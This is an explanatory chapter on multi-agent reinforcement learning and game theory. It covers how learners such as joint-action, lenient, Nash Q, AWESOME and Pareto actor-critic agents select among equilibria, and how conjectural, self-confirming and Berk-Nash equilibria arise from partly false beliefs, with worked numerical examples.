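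Joint-action learners are slow to move to better joint actions because, like players using fictitious play, they base their beliefs on counts of all past rounds. If agent 1 has watched agent 2 choose C 200 times, it needs to see 1,000 rounds of B before it switches to B too. Claus and Boutilier mention that basing beliefs on a window of recent rounds helped considerably in their first experiments.

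They also give a theorem, with an informal argument for it. If the agents keep trying every action, shrink their step sizes at a suitable rate, and explore less and less, the probability that they are playing a pure equilibrium approaches 1. This holds for both kinds of learner, but the equilibrium need not be the best one. In the climbing game, the agents could settle on the equilibrium worth 7 instead of the one worth 11. The authors doubt that the guarantee is very useful in practice for complicated games, because the decline in exploration that makes the agents settle also delays any later switch.

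### Assuming the best of a partner

Joint-action learners who settle on B in the penalty game have usually tried the other combinations too. Their tables contain the two entries worth 10, so they have all the information they need to see that they could do better. One agent could play A for a while, at a cost, to induce the other to follow. Claus and Boutilier note that working out when this pays is a hard planning problem, and propose three cheaper rules for exploration:

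- Optimistic exploration values each action by its best joint entry, MaxQ(aᵢ), as if the partner would always choose the matching action.
- Weighted optimistic exploration multiplies that entry by the probability that the partner will in fact choose the matching action.
- The combined rule averages MaxQ(aᵢ) with the ordinary expected value EV(aᵢ). In their experiment both had equal weight.

They tried these on the penalty game with k = −10. Optimistic exploration did badly, because A and C both have a best entry of 10 and the rule ignores the partner's past actions. Two agents that pick between A and C independently and at random earn 10 half the time and −10 half the time, averaging 0, less than they would get from B. Weighted optimistic exploration reached an equilibrium worth 10 every time, and so did the combined rule, which also earned more during learning. Under uniform beliefs, the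 combined rule scores A and C at 5 each and B at 1.3. Once the partner has chosen A slightly more often than C, A has the higher expected value, which breaks the tie.

Beliefs therefore remain useful to an optimistic agent when there is more than one best outcome. The climbing game has only one, and optimistic agents can find it without beliefs because action A has the highest maximum payoff for both of them.

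### When low rewards are the partner's fault

An independent learner has no table of joint-action values to be optimistic about, but it can be selective about which rewards it learns from. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) uses a small game to show why this might help.

| Shared reward | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
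|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a partner acting at random, A earns 3.3 on average, B earns 3.7 and C earns 4.3, so agents that learn from averages tend to settle on C and earn 7. Researchers use the term relative overgeneralization for this tendency to prefer an action that does reasonably well with many partner actions to one that does very well with the right partner action. If the agents instead judge each action by the best reward it has ever produced, A scores 10, B scores 6 and C scores 7, so both agents choose A.

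Wei and Luke remark that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. In a two-action game with shared rewards, let x be the reward when both agents take the better action, w the reward when both take the other one, y the reward when only agent 1 takes the better action, and z the reward when only agent 2 does. To mislead agent 1 on average, z + w must exceed x + y, and to mislead agent 2, y + w must exceed x + z. Adding the two inequalities gives w > x, which contradicts the assumption that x is better. The stag hunt can mislead both hunters with only two actions because its rewards aren't shared.

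Learning only from the best rewards works if a low reward always means the partner did the wrong thing, but some rewards are low or high by chance. Suppose both agents get 0 or 14 with equal probability when they play C, instead of 7 every time. The average is the same, but the best reward for C is now 14, so an agent that remembers only the best reward for each action will choose C over A.

Hysteretic Q-learning, a milder form of optimism, has the same weakness. It takes larger steps when a reward is better than expected than when it is worse. If the upward steps are ten times as large and the partner acts at random, the estimates for A, B and C in the original game settle near 8.3, 5.4 and 6.3, so the agent correctly ranks A first. With the noisy version of C, the estimate for C rises to about 10.1, and the agent prefers C again.

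When rewards are noisy, a joint-action learner has an advantage that didn't show up in the 1998 comparison. It can average out the noise separately for each combination of actions, and be optimistic only about which action its partner will choose. An independent learner sees one stream of rewards for each of its own actions, so it can't tell whether a low reward came from noise or from its partner's choice.

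Lenient learning tries to get around this by making agents less forgiving over time. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, a report first circulated in 2005, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) argue that an agent should ignore most low rewards at first, while its teammates are still choosing poor actions, and ignore fewer as everyone improves. They tested the idea with an evolutionary algorithm in which each agent judged an action by its best result with several sampled partner actions. The rewards had a broad peak of 950 and a narrow peak of 1,050.

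With one sampled partner action, the final reward averaged 960 over 250 runs, which suggests that about nine runs in ten ended on the lower hill. The best fixed number of samples was nine, with an average of 1,042. Starting with ten samples and soon dropping to two gave an average of 1,047 with the same amount of computation. The experiment shows that early lenience helps, but because the rewards contained no noise, it doesn't test whether later strictness protects against bad luck.

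Wei and Luke test a lenient version of Q-learning, whose estimates start close to the maximum of the rewards it sees and move gradually towards the average. Across a set of games that included random rewards and random transitions between states, it was in the top-ranked group more often than any other method they compared. They also cite an earlier finding by Sullivan and colleagues that lenient learners easily reached the best equilibrium with copies of themselves but struggled with partners that used a different algorithm. If a partner's behaviour isn't improving, it doesn't get easier to coordinate with while the agent is being lenient.

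### Using a computed equilibrium as the prediction

The learners described so far predict their partner's actions from experience or from optimistic assumptions. An agent that knows all the agents' payoffs can instead compute an equilibrium and predict that the others will follow it. This approach is attractive in stochastic games, where the value of an action depends on what all the agents will do in later states.

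Nash Q-learning is the best-known example. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe an agent that keeps values for joint actions and updates them on the assumption that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium in the next state:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′) ]

Here a is a joint action, and Nashᵢ(s′) is agent i's payoff at an equilibrium of the one-shot game whose payoffs are all agents' current Q-values in state s′. Single-agent Q-learning uses the maximum Q-value in s′ instead of Nashᵢ(s′). To compute the equilibrium, the agent also needs the other agents' Q-values, so it keeps a table for each of them and updates it from the rewards it sees that agent receive.

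If the one-shot game has several equilibria with different payoffs, the update doesn't determine which payoff to use. For example, suppose two hunters can stay at home for 3.2 each or walk to the forest and play the stag hunt one step later, with γ = 0.9. A hunter who expects the stag equilibrium values the trip at 3.6, and one who expects the hare equilibrium values it at 2.7, so they disagree about whether to go. In longer games, such disagreements spread back through all the states that lead to the ambiguous one.

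The convergence proof avoids the problem by assuming a strong condition. Roughly, the one-shot games that come up during learning must either all have a joint action that is best for everybody or all have an equilibrium at which each agent would benefit if the others deviated. Hu and Wellman tried the method on two grid games that violate this condition. In one, all equilibria led to the same Q-values, and learning always converged. The other had three different equilibrium Q-functions, and learning sometimes failed to converge. Multiple equilibria don't prevent convergence as long as they all have the same value to each agent.

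Nash Q-learning still did better than ordinary Q-learning in both games. The agents were more likely to find a jointly optimal path, and both benefited even if only one of them used Nash Q-learning. But the method doesn't solve the equilibrium selection problem. Hu and Wellman (1998) acknowledged this when they introduced it in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, and recommended combining it with other learning techniques when a game has more than one equilibrium.

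Fully cooperative games have this difficulty even though they involve no conflict, while zero-sum games avoid it because all their equilibria have the same value. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that agents with very little information converge to an approximate equilibrium in both kinds of game. The approximation error is proportional to how much the agents explore. The cooperative case was harder to prove, partly because different equilibria can have different values. The result guarantees that the agents get close to some equilibrium, as Claus and Boutilier's theorem did for repeated games.

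### A fallback that everyone must share

An agent that predicts equilibrium play will be wrong if the other agent isn't playing an equilibrium. It can hedge by keeping the prediction only while the evidence supports it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) applied this principle to repeated games in their algorithm *AWESOME* ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium"). They designed it to learn a best response to any opponent with a fixed policy, and to reach a Nash equilibrium when every agent uses it. Earlier methods achieved both only under much tighter restrictions, such as two players with two actions each, or required agents to observe each other's action probabilities instead of just their actions.

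An AWESOME agent knows the payoffs and computes one equilibrium before play begins. It then works in epochs, each lasting many rounds:

1. It plays its part of the computed equilibrium. After each epoch, it compares every player's action frequencies, including its own, with the equilibrium probabilities.
2. If any of them differ by more than a threshold, it gives up the equilibrium hypothesis and switches to a single action chosen at random.
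3. After each further epoch, it changes to another action if that would have done significantly better against what the others just played.
4. If anyone's frequencies change too much from one epoch to the next, it concludes that the players aren't stationary, forgets everything and starts again from step 1.

The agent checks its own action frequencies because other AWESOME agents are checking them too. If by chance its actions are an unrepresentative sample of its mixed policy, the others will abandon the equilibrium, so it has to do the same at the same moment. The thresholds shrink over time, but the epochs grow fast enough that false alarms become rare. After any restart, the agents have some chance of never having another false alarm, so with probability one they eventually stop restarting.

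The proof that AWESOME agents converge together assumes that they have all computed the same equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this natural, since the agents share an algorithm. Suppose that one hunter has computed the stag equilibrium and the other the hare equilibrium. After the first epoch, each sees that the other isn't following the expected equilibrium, and both pick an action at random. If they pick the same one, each is best responding to the other, and they stay there. If they don't, one of them eventually switches, and the change makes both restart. They eventually settle down, but chance determines whether they hunt stag or hare. In a game with several mixed equilibria and no pure one, no pair of actions is a mutual best response, so they could go on restarting forever. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that each agent choose a new equilibrium at random after every restart,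 so that their choices eventually coincide.

Agents that have computed the same equilibrium don't always converge to it. If the equilibrium is mixed, they may wrongly conclude that someone has deviated from it and each switch to a random single action. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that if those actions happen to form a pure equilibrium, the agents will stay there instead.

The experiments with AWESOME used rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game, in which fictitious play cycles. Against an opponent with a fixed mixed policy, fictitious play found the best response sooner than AWESOME, which first had to reject its equilibrium hypothesis. When AWESOME played against itself in Shapley's game, it stayed at equilibrium throughout because the agents started there and never had reason to leave. The algorithm works with any equilibrium, including the one with the highest total payoff, so whoever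 programs the equilibrium computation selects the equilibrium before learning starts. In the stag hunt, if both hunters' programs compute the hare equilibrium, the hunters will hunt hare forever, because neither will see the other deviate from it.

### Building optimism into training

In the 2020s, deep learning methods still had the same trouble with the penalty and climbing games that table-based learners had in 1998. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used optimism to address it. They considered only no-conflict games, in which the same joint policies maximise every agent's return. The stag hunt is one, because both hunters do best when they hunt the stag together.

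An actor-critic method trains two components together: a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which holds the policy and shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. In Pareto actor-critic, the critic estimates Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for joint actions. When agent i updates its policy, it values each of its own actions at the maximum over the others' actions:

max Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), taken over a₋ᵢ

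In the textbook's version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth only 2 if both agents hunt hare. Against a partner acting at random, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.5, but under the optimistic assumption they are worth 4 and 3. These values don't depend on the partner's actual policy, so an agent that makes the optimistic assumption keeps moving towards stag even if its partner has hunted only hare for a thousand rounds.

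Ignoring the evidence works because the agents are trained together and all make the same assumption. They need access to each other's actions during training, but afterwards each acts on its own observations. The method reached the best pure equilibrium in all 21 distinct no-conflict games with two players and two actions, and in three larger games, including the penalty and climbing games. Two widely used policy-gradient methods, MAPPO and MAA2C, found a best equilibrium in the penalty game but reached a worse outcome in the climbing game.

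Like Pareto actor-critic, Friend-Q learning assumes that the other agents will choose the best matching action, but it acts directly on the resulting values. It solved the climbing game. In the penalty game, which has two optimal equilibria, the agents sometimes chose actions from different equilibria and incurred the penalty of 100. Pareto actor-critic coordinated in all its runs, although its optimistic values don't favour either equilibrium. Small estimation errors and gradual changes in the agents' policies probably break the tie. The comparison used only five runs of each method.

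The larger tests had similar incentives. In one, two agents earned 1 for picking up food together and lost 0.6 if they failed to coordinate. Only Pareto actor-critic and its variant earned returns significantly above zero. In another, agents had to push a boulder together. Pareto actor-critic earned negative returns for the first half of training because it kept trying a joint action that was failing, but it ended with higher returns than any other method. The same persistence would lead to large losses if a partner never learned to cooperate.

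Taking the maximum also takes a lot of computation when there are many agents. Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint actions in every state. The variant approximates the maximum by adding up values for single agents and pairs. It handled up to nine agents, but failed in a three-agent climbing game, where the best reward requires all three to act together and no pair can produce any part of it.

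### Choosing the learning rule to choose the equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues offer a more general method, which builds on known results from game theory about which equilibria various learning rules favour in one-shot games when mistakes are rare. The January 2026 revision of their paper extends these results to stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. A critic estimates the value of every joint action in every state and stage. The actor then treats those values as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies one of the learning rules.

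The proof works backwards from the last stage, where the values are just the rewards. The actor is therefore playing an ordinary repeated game there, and existing theory describes its long-run behaviour. Once the average results of that stage converge, the values at the stage before it converge too, and the argument repeats. The proof assumes that the rule can eventually get from any state of play to any other, and that the probability of each change shrinks like a power of the mistake rate ε. Then, as ε goes to zero, the agents play only the outcomes that the rule makes stochastically stable, given what they will do in later stages.

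The outcome depends on the learning rule. Log-linear learning selects the outcome with the highest potential, which in the stag hunt is joint hare hunting. In games with shared rewards, the reward is the potential. Log-linear learning would therefore eventually select the joint action with reward 11 in the climbing game, whereas Claus and Boutilier's learners settled on the one with reward 7.

Moving from a payoff of 7 to 11 can take a very long time. Under log-linear learning, an action whose payoff is d lower than the best action's is ε^d times as likely to be chosen as the best action, and the agents have to pass through a joint action with a payoff of 0. With ε = 0.1, I estimate the average wait is more than 20 million revisions.

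A rule devised by Jason Marden and colleagues directly favours high total rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each agent is either content or discontent. A discontent agent acts at random, while a content agent repeats its last action and only rarely tries another. As long as nobody changes action, content agents stay content. Otherwise, an agent that receives reward r becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where ε is between 0 and 1, so higher rewards make it more likely to stop searching.

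The chance that n agents all become content at once is ε^(n − R), where R is their total reward. Dividing the payoffs in the last stag hunt by 4 gives each hunter 1 for joint stag and 0.5 for joint hare. With ε = 0.01, two searching hunters who both happen to hunt stag are certain to settle there, while two who both happen to hunt hare settle there only one time in 100. A content pair is about equally unlikely to leave either outcome, so in the long run the pair spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

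Zhang and colleagues tried both rules for the actor on a two-stage stag hunt, keeping everything else the same. Each hunter earned 3.75 if both hunted stag at both stages, while two hare hunters shared a reward of 2. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards hare and Marden's rule moved towards stag.

Marden's rule also requires interdependence, meaning that any group of agents can affect the payoff of someone outside the group by changing their actions. The original stag hunt doesn't meet this requirement, since a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the partner does. The outcome with the highest total payoff also may not be an equilibrium, and then an agent would gain at the others' expense by dropping the rule and best responding. Another rule avoids this by selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, if a suitable equilibrium exists.

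The guarantees apply only in the long run, and Zhang and colleagues don't bound how long selection takes. They also say the version that learns from samples isn't yet efficient enough for practical use. Each agent must observe the others' actions and store a value for every joint action. With ten agents and four actions each, every agent stores about a million values for each state and stage, while an independent learner would store four.

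## Wrong conjectures that the evidence never contradicts

Two AWESOME hunters who have both computed the hare equilibrium predict each other correctly. But an agent can also settle into a routine with a partly false conjecture, like the hunter who hunts hare every day and never discovers that her partner plays tit-for-tat.

### Expectations that come true

The idea comes from economics. Hahn's *Exercises in Conjectural Equilibria* (1978, first published as a journal article in 1977) considers people who trade at prices that don't balance supply and demand. A seller who can't sell as much as she wants has to guess how much more she would sell at a lower price. Hahn calls this guess a conjecture. The economy is in a conjectural equilibrium if people complete the trades they want and nobody, given their conjecture, expects to gain by changing a price.

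Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, applied the idea to agents that learn. Each agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and everyone's actions together determine what agent i sees, sᵢ(a), such as the prices in a market. The agent's conjecture Cᵢ is a function that gives what it expects to see after each action it could take. A joint action a* and a set of conjectures form a conjectural equilibrium if two conditions hold for every agent:

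1. The action aᵢ* gives the highest payoff when the agent expects to see Cᵢ(aᵢ) after each action aᵢ.
2. The agent sees what it expected: Cᵢ(aᵢ*) = sᵢ(a*).

The second condition applies only to the action the agent takes. If the conjecture also had to be right about every other action, given what the other agents are doing, the result would be a Nash equilibrium.

Wellman and Hu studied a simulated market in which agents exchange goods. Competitive agents take prices as given. In effect, they conjecture that the price doesn't depend on how much they buy. At prices that clear the market, each agent sees the price it expected and buys what it wants at that price, so an ordinary competitive equilibrium is a conjectural equilibrium.

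They then introduced an agent that conjectures that the price of a good is α + βz, where z is the net amount the agent buys, and revises this conjecture as it observes prices. An agent that takes prices as given is the special case β = 0. The market reliably converged to a conjectural equilibrium, but the result was very sensitive to the agent's initial belief. With some initial beliefs, the agent did better than if it had taken prices as given, and with others it did worse.

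A simpler market with one good shows how modelling other agents can backfire. Suppose the price is 2 + z when the agent buys z units, and its payoff is 10z − z²/2 minus what it pays. The agent forecasts a price of α + βz, keeps β fixed, and moves α by half of its forecast error after each round. It ends up buying 8/(2 + β) units, whatever the starting value of α.

| Conjectured slope β | Units bought | Price expected and seen | Agent's net benefit |
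|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (takes price as given) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 (correct) | 2.67 | 4.67 | 10.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 |

The agent's forecast is exactly right in every row. With β = 6, it believes buying a second unit would push the price from 3 to 9, when the price would really rise to 4. So it buys one unit, pays the price it expected, and ends up worse off than an agent with no model of the others.

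Letting the agent adjust β as well doesn't solve the problem if the agent reacts only to its latest error, because it stops adjusting once its forecast is right. An agent that fitted a line to all its past rounds would find the true slope, but only because the other traders in this example never change their behaviour.

Wellman and Hu call this self-fulfilling bias. The agent's actions tend to produce what it expects to see, so its conjecture becomes correct about the action it takes but can stay wrong about all the others.

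### What agents can be wrong about

A conjecture in this sense is about what the agent sees and need not include an explanation for it. Game theorists usually study players' beliefs about each other's policies. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), each player best responds to beliefs about the others' play, which must be correct in situations that arise but can be wrong about what the others would do elsewhere.

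In the stag hunt with the tit-for-tat partner, the agent believes that its partner hunts hare regardless, and the partner may believe the same about the agent. Each is then best responding to its belief and sees nothing that contradicts it, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium if the agent is patient, because hunting stag would do better against the partner's real policy. But the outcome, hare every day, is the same as in the Nash equilibrium where both really do hunt hare regardless. The same argument works for any two players, because if each really would react as the other believes, the beliefs would be true and both players would still act the same way.

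With three players, wrong conjectures can lead to an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. Suppose two firms have a contract that earns each of them 1 a year. If either firm ends it, an arbitrator awards 3 to one firm and nothing to the other, without knowing which of them ended it. Each firm thinks the arbitrator would favour the other, so both keep the contract and the arbitrator never has to decide. At least one firm is mistaken, because the arbitrator must favour one of them with a probability of at least one half, and that firm would earn at least 1.5 on average by ending the contract, compared with 1 by keeping it.

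Levine and Fudenberg also gave conditions under which the outcome must be a Nash outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems, which relied on a condition of consistency between beliefs.

In both of these concepts, an agent is right about whatever it sees regularly. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, drop this requirement too. Their agent considers only a limited set of models, each with a parameter θ, and the truth may not be among them. If the agent takes action x with probability σ(x), it measures how badly a model fits by

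K(θ) = Σ σ(x) E[ ln ( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ],

where Q(y | x) is the true probability of seeing y after action x, Q_θ(y | x) is the model's probability, and E averages over what the agent really sees. K is 0 if the model is exactly right about every action the agent takes, and larger the worse it fits. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, every agent acts optimally on a belief that gives weight only to the models with the lowest K.

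Their first example is a seller who can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so her average revenue is 68 or 20. She believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4, both outside the ranges she considered possible from the start.

If she always charges 2, the line 40 − 3 × price fits her sales perfectly. But it predicts that she would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, so she wants to switch. If she always charges 10, every line that fits predicts a revenue of more than 50 at the low price, so she wants to switch back. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, she charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. Her best-fitting line predicts average sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high price, which makes the two prices look equally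 good. Both predictions are wrong, even though she keeps trying both prices forever.

Esponda and Pouzo also analyse a buyer who misunderstands sellers. Suppose, for example, that an item's value to its seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the seller accepts any offer of at least that value. The item is always worth 30 more to the buyer. Her best offer is 30, which earns her 4.5 on average. But she believes that what a seller will accept is unrelated to the item's value.

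If she learns the value only of items she buys, she settles on offering 20. The items she buys at that price are worth 40 on average, and 20 would be the best offer if the average were 40 at every price. If she also learns the value of items she fails to buy, she sees an average of 80 and offers 40. She earns 4 on average in both cases. The extra information changes her mistake from offering too little to offering too much, because her model doesn't allow for higher offers attracting better items.

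If the truth is among the models that each agent considers, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If the evidence also leaves only one possible belief about the actions an agent doesn't take, the Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo also show that if agents update by Bayes' rule and their behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Like players in fictitious play, these agents assume that their environment doesn't change.

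*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases an algorithm on this theory. Its example of a harmful wrong conjecture is NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack whose real purpose was destruction. Researchers at first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware.

In their game, an attacker tries to compromise servers while a defender, who sees only security alerts, decides when to interrupt service and restore them. Each side holds a probability distribution over models of the game that may not include the true one. It updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, then improves its strategy by looking a few steps ahead in the model it currently conjectures.

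Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures converge to best fits and describe the resulting steady state as a variant of Berk-Nash equilibrium. They tested the method on a replica of an IT system with 64 virtual servers and 10 types of attack. It adapted to changes in network traffic and outperformed the intrusion-prevention system Snort on several measures, including the share of attacks blocked. In simulations, it also converged faster than existing reinforcement learning methods. Even the best-fitting model can fit poorly, however, so such a defender's performance depends on which models its designers include.

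### Two firms that expect a reaction

An agent's conjecture can affect a whole market if the other agents hold similar ones. Suppose two firms choose outputs q₁ and q₂, have no costs, and sell at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. Each firm conjectures that if it produces one more unit, the other will change its output by r. Economists call r a conjectural variation.

An extra unit brings in the current price, but the firm believes it also lowers the price of the firm's existing q units by 1 + r. The firm stops expanding when the two effects balance, at 12 − q₁ − q₂ = (1 + r)q. If both firms produce q, this becomes 12 − 2q = (1 + r)q, so q = 12/(3 + r).

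| Conjectured reaction r | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| −1/2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a conjectural equilibrium if each firm also predicts the other's current output correctly. With r = 1, each firm produces 3 and correctly expects the other to produce 3. The firms choose simultaneously, so neither can react to the other within a round, and the only correct conjecture about that round is r = 0. That conjecture gives the game's Nash equilibrium, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium. But both firms earn more if they both mistakenly believe that r = 1, because each then limits its output, thinking the other would match any increase.

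The obvious objection is that r is arbitrary. In this market, every common output above 0 and up to 6 is an equilibrium for some value of r. Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025), in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, note more generally that any point in a game is an equilibrium under some conjectures. A theory that allows any outcome predicts nothing unless it also explains where the conjectures come from.

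The economists Menezes and Quiggin trace the approach to Arthur Bowley's work in 1924. They report that much empirical research on industries still uses it, and they agree that this is unsatisfactory. A researcher can estimate r from prices and outputs, but a high estimate might only mean that prices are high for reasons unrelated to what the firms believe.

One reply is to require conjectures to be consistent. Perry (1982), in *Oligopoly and Consistent Conjectural Variations*, calls a conjecture consistent if it matches the other firms' optimal response at the equilibrium the conjecture produces. In the duopoly, a firm with conjecture r responds to the other's output q by producing (12 − q)/(2 + r), so its output actually changes by −1/(2 + r) for each unit the other adds. Consistency requires r = −1/(2 + r), or (r + 1)² = 0. The only solution is r = −1, the row where both firms earn nothing.

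If the firms start at r = 0 and repeatedly replace r with the other firm's actual reaction, r goes from 0 to −1/2, −2/3 and −3/4, approaching −1. Each firm's profit falls from 16 to 11.5, 8.8 and 7.1, approaching zero. At r = −1, each firm believes that the other would exactly offset any change in its output, so it expects a price of 0 whatever it does and sees producing 6 as no better than producing any other amount.

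Perry finds that this competitive outcome is the consistent one whenever marginal costs are constant and the number of firms is fixed. If marginal costs rise with output, the consistent conjecture lies between the competitive one and r = 0. For example, if each firm's marginal cost equals its output, r is about −0.38.

Consistency therefore makes the prediction more definite, at least in simple markets, but it's unclear why firms' conjectures should be consistent. Firms would need to know how a rival responds to outputs it may never have seen. Hahn concluded from his examples that looking for rational conjectural equilibria is not fruitful. Morri and colleagues add that it is hard to establish even that consistent conjectures exist.

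### What an experiment reveals, and what it costs

An agent can test its conjecture by changing its action. Suppose both firms hold r = 1 and one raises its output from 3 to 4. It expects the other firm to match the increase, which would lower its own profit from 18 to 16. But the other firm has already chosen 3, so the price is 5 and the firm that raised its output earns 20. This single round is enough to show that the conjecture was wrong about immediate reactions. If both firms then switch to r = 0, however, their profits fall to 16 each.

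At r = −1, both firms gain from correct conjectures. A firm that cuts its output from 6 to 5 expects the price to stay at 0, but it actually sells 5 units at a price of 1. More accurate conjectures can therefore raise or lower everyone's payoff, depending on which mistake they correct.

Some experiments involve larger losses. Suppose a hunter thinks her partner either plays tit-for-tat or always hunts hare, and both have been hunting hare. She could test this by hunting stag for two days. She loses 3 on the first day. If her partner copies her, she gains 1 a day from the second day on. Otherwise, she loses another 3 and gives up. If she values each day at 99% of the one before, the test is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that her partner plays tit-for-tat is at least 6%. If she values each day at 90% of the one before, the chance must be at least 49%.

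A rational but impatient hunter may therefore keep a false belief forever because testing it would reduce its payoff too much. The loss can be much larger than 3 in games like the penalty game, where two agents who try different good actions at the same time can lose 100.

A short experiment also can't reveal slow reactions, such as a rival firm that retaliates a month later. During a longer experiment, the rival may start to treat the firm's experimental behavior as its new policy.

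Experiments help least when none of the agent's models is true. Esponda and Pouzo contrast their theory with earlier work in which false beliefs survive because experimenting lowers the agent's payoff. In their examples, a seller keeps charging both available prices and a fully informed buyer sees the value of every item, yet neither learns the truth. They would need a different kind of model, but Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the models they already have.

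### Learning conjectures, and designing them

Morri and colleagues have developed an algorithm for learning conjectures before play begins. It applies to Stackelberg games, where one or more leaders act first and a follower responds after seeing what they did. Leaders usually don't know how the follower will respond, and they also have to predict each other. The algorithm, COSTAL, has two stages:

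1. The players run through many random situations. In each one, the algorithm computes every player's best response, adds some noise, and records it alongside the actions the leaders happened to take. Each leader then fits a function, such as a straight line or a small neural network, that predicts each other player's response from the leader's own action.
2. Each leader treats its fitted functions as fixed, substitutes them into its objective, and improves its own action by following the gradient.

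Morri and colleagues prove that the second stage converges to a local conjectural Stackelberg equilibrium. Fixing the conjectures makes this easier to prove, because each leader then faces a separate problem that doesn't depend on what the others actually do. Convergence also means less here than in Wellman and Hu's sense, because the basic definition of this equilibrium doesn't require leaders to observe what they expected. Leaders could therefore find their conjectures contradicted as soon as they checked them against the evidence.

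COSTAL was tested on two small games. In the first, two leaders choose positions and a follower places a target halfway between them. Each leader loses by being far from the target but gains more, up to a point, if the other leader is far from it. With ordinary gradient descent, both leaders ended up in the same place and earned 0. With conjectures, they settled some distance apart and earned more than 0, although each could earn at most about 0.09 if they stood equally far from the target.

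The second game, devised by Geert Jan Olsder, has the form of price competition between two firms. The players earn about 19,980 and 6,720 at the Nash equilibrium, and 32,321 and 19,220 if they hold consistent conjectures. With consistent conjectures, both charge more because each expects the other to respond to a price increase by raising its own price. Computing these conjectures requires detailed knowledge of the other player's objective. COSTAL didn't need that knowledge, and it always did better than the Nash equilibrium in this game.

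If conjectures help determine the equilibrium, someone could choose them to bring about a particular one. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator who first picks a target, such as the joint action with the highest total payoff. The coordinator then gives each player a conjecture that correctly predicts the others' actions at the target and makes the player's own part of the target their best choice. A straight line is often enough, because its height can be set to make the prediction correct and its slope to make the target action best.

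The simplest example is a common resource of size K. Two players take x₁ and x₂, and each gets a payoff of ln xᵢ + ln(K − x₁ − x₂). At the Nash equilibrium each takes K/3, but both would be better off if each took K/4. A coordinator tells each player to expect the other to match whatever amount it takes. Each then maximises ln x + ln(K − 2x) and takes K/4.

With K = 12, these payoffs are the logarithms of the duopoly profits above, and the designed conjecture is r = 1. The same belief that protects a shared resource would raise the price that two firms charge their customers from 4 to 6. The belief is equally easy to disprove in both settings. A player who takes 4.5 while the other takes 3 would earn the equivalent of 20.25 instead of 18, so the design works only while neither player experiments.

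In Olsder's game, designed conjectures supported the outcome with the highest total payoff and raised the first player's payoff from 19,984 to 38,040. But a conjecture that correctly predicts the other players at the target may not keep a player there. In a game where player 1 earns x₁x₂ and player 2 loses the same amount, the only Nash equilibrium is at zero. If player 1 conjectures that x₂ will equal x₁, the conjecture is correct at zero, but player 1 expects to earn x₁² and so wants to move as far away as possible. If player 1 conjectures that x₂ will equal −x₁, it expects to earn −x₁² and stays. Morri and colleagues obtain the second kind of conjecture by also requiring its slope to match the other player's best response. Gradient ascent then reached the equilibrium very quickly.

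Players might not trust conjectures from a coordinator, so the paper also has a decentralised version. The coordinator tells each player only what payoff it would earn at the target, and the player finds an action and a conjecture that make this payoff look achievable and optimal. In a test with up to 50 players contributing to a common goal, the centralised version sometimes failed to find a solution in the largest groups, while the decentralised version always found one. When the players had the same preferences, the best version of the method beat the Nash equilibrium at every group size.

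When the players' preferences differ, the game still has a Nash equilibrium, because contributions can't be negative. The player with the lowest cost relative to the benefit contributes everything, or nobody contributes if the cost is too high even for that player. The paper mistakenly states that there is no Nash equilibrium to compare with in this case.

The decentralised version doesn't guarantee that the players reach the target. Suppose the coordinator tells both firms in the duopoly to aim for a profit of 18. A firm could produce 6 units because it conjectures that the other will produce 3 and would cut back by half a unit for every extra unit the firm made. It then expects to earn 18, and expects that no other output would earn more. If both firms reason this way, they produce 12 units in total, the price is 0, and neither earns anything. They would see their mistake in the first round,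 but the method has no step for revising conjectures after play.

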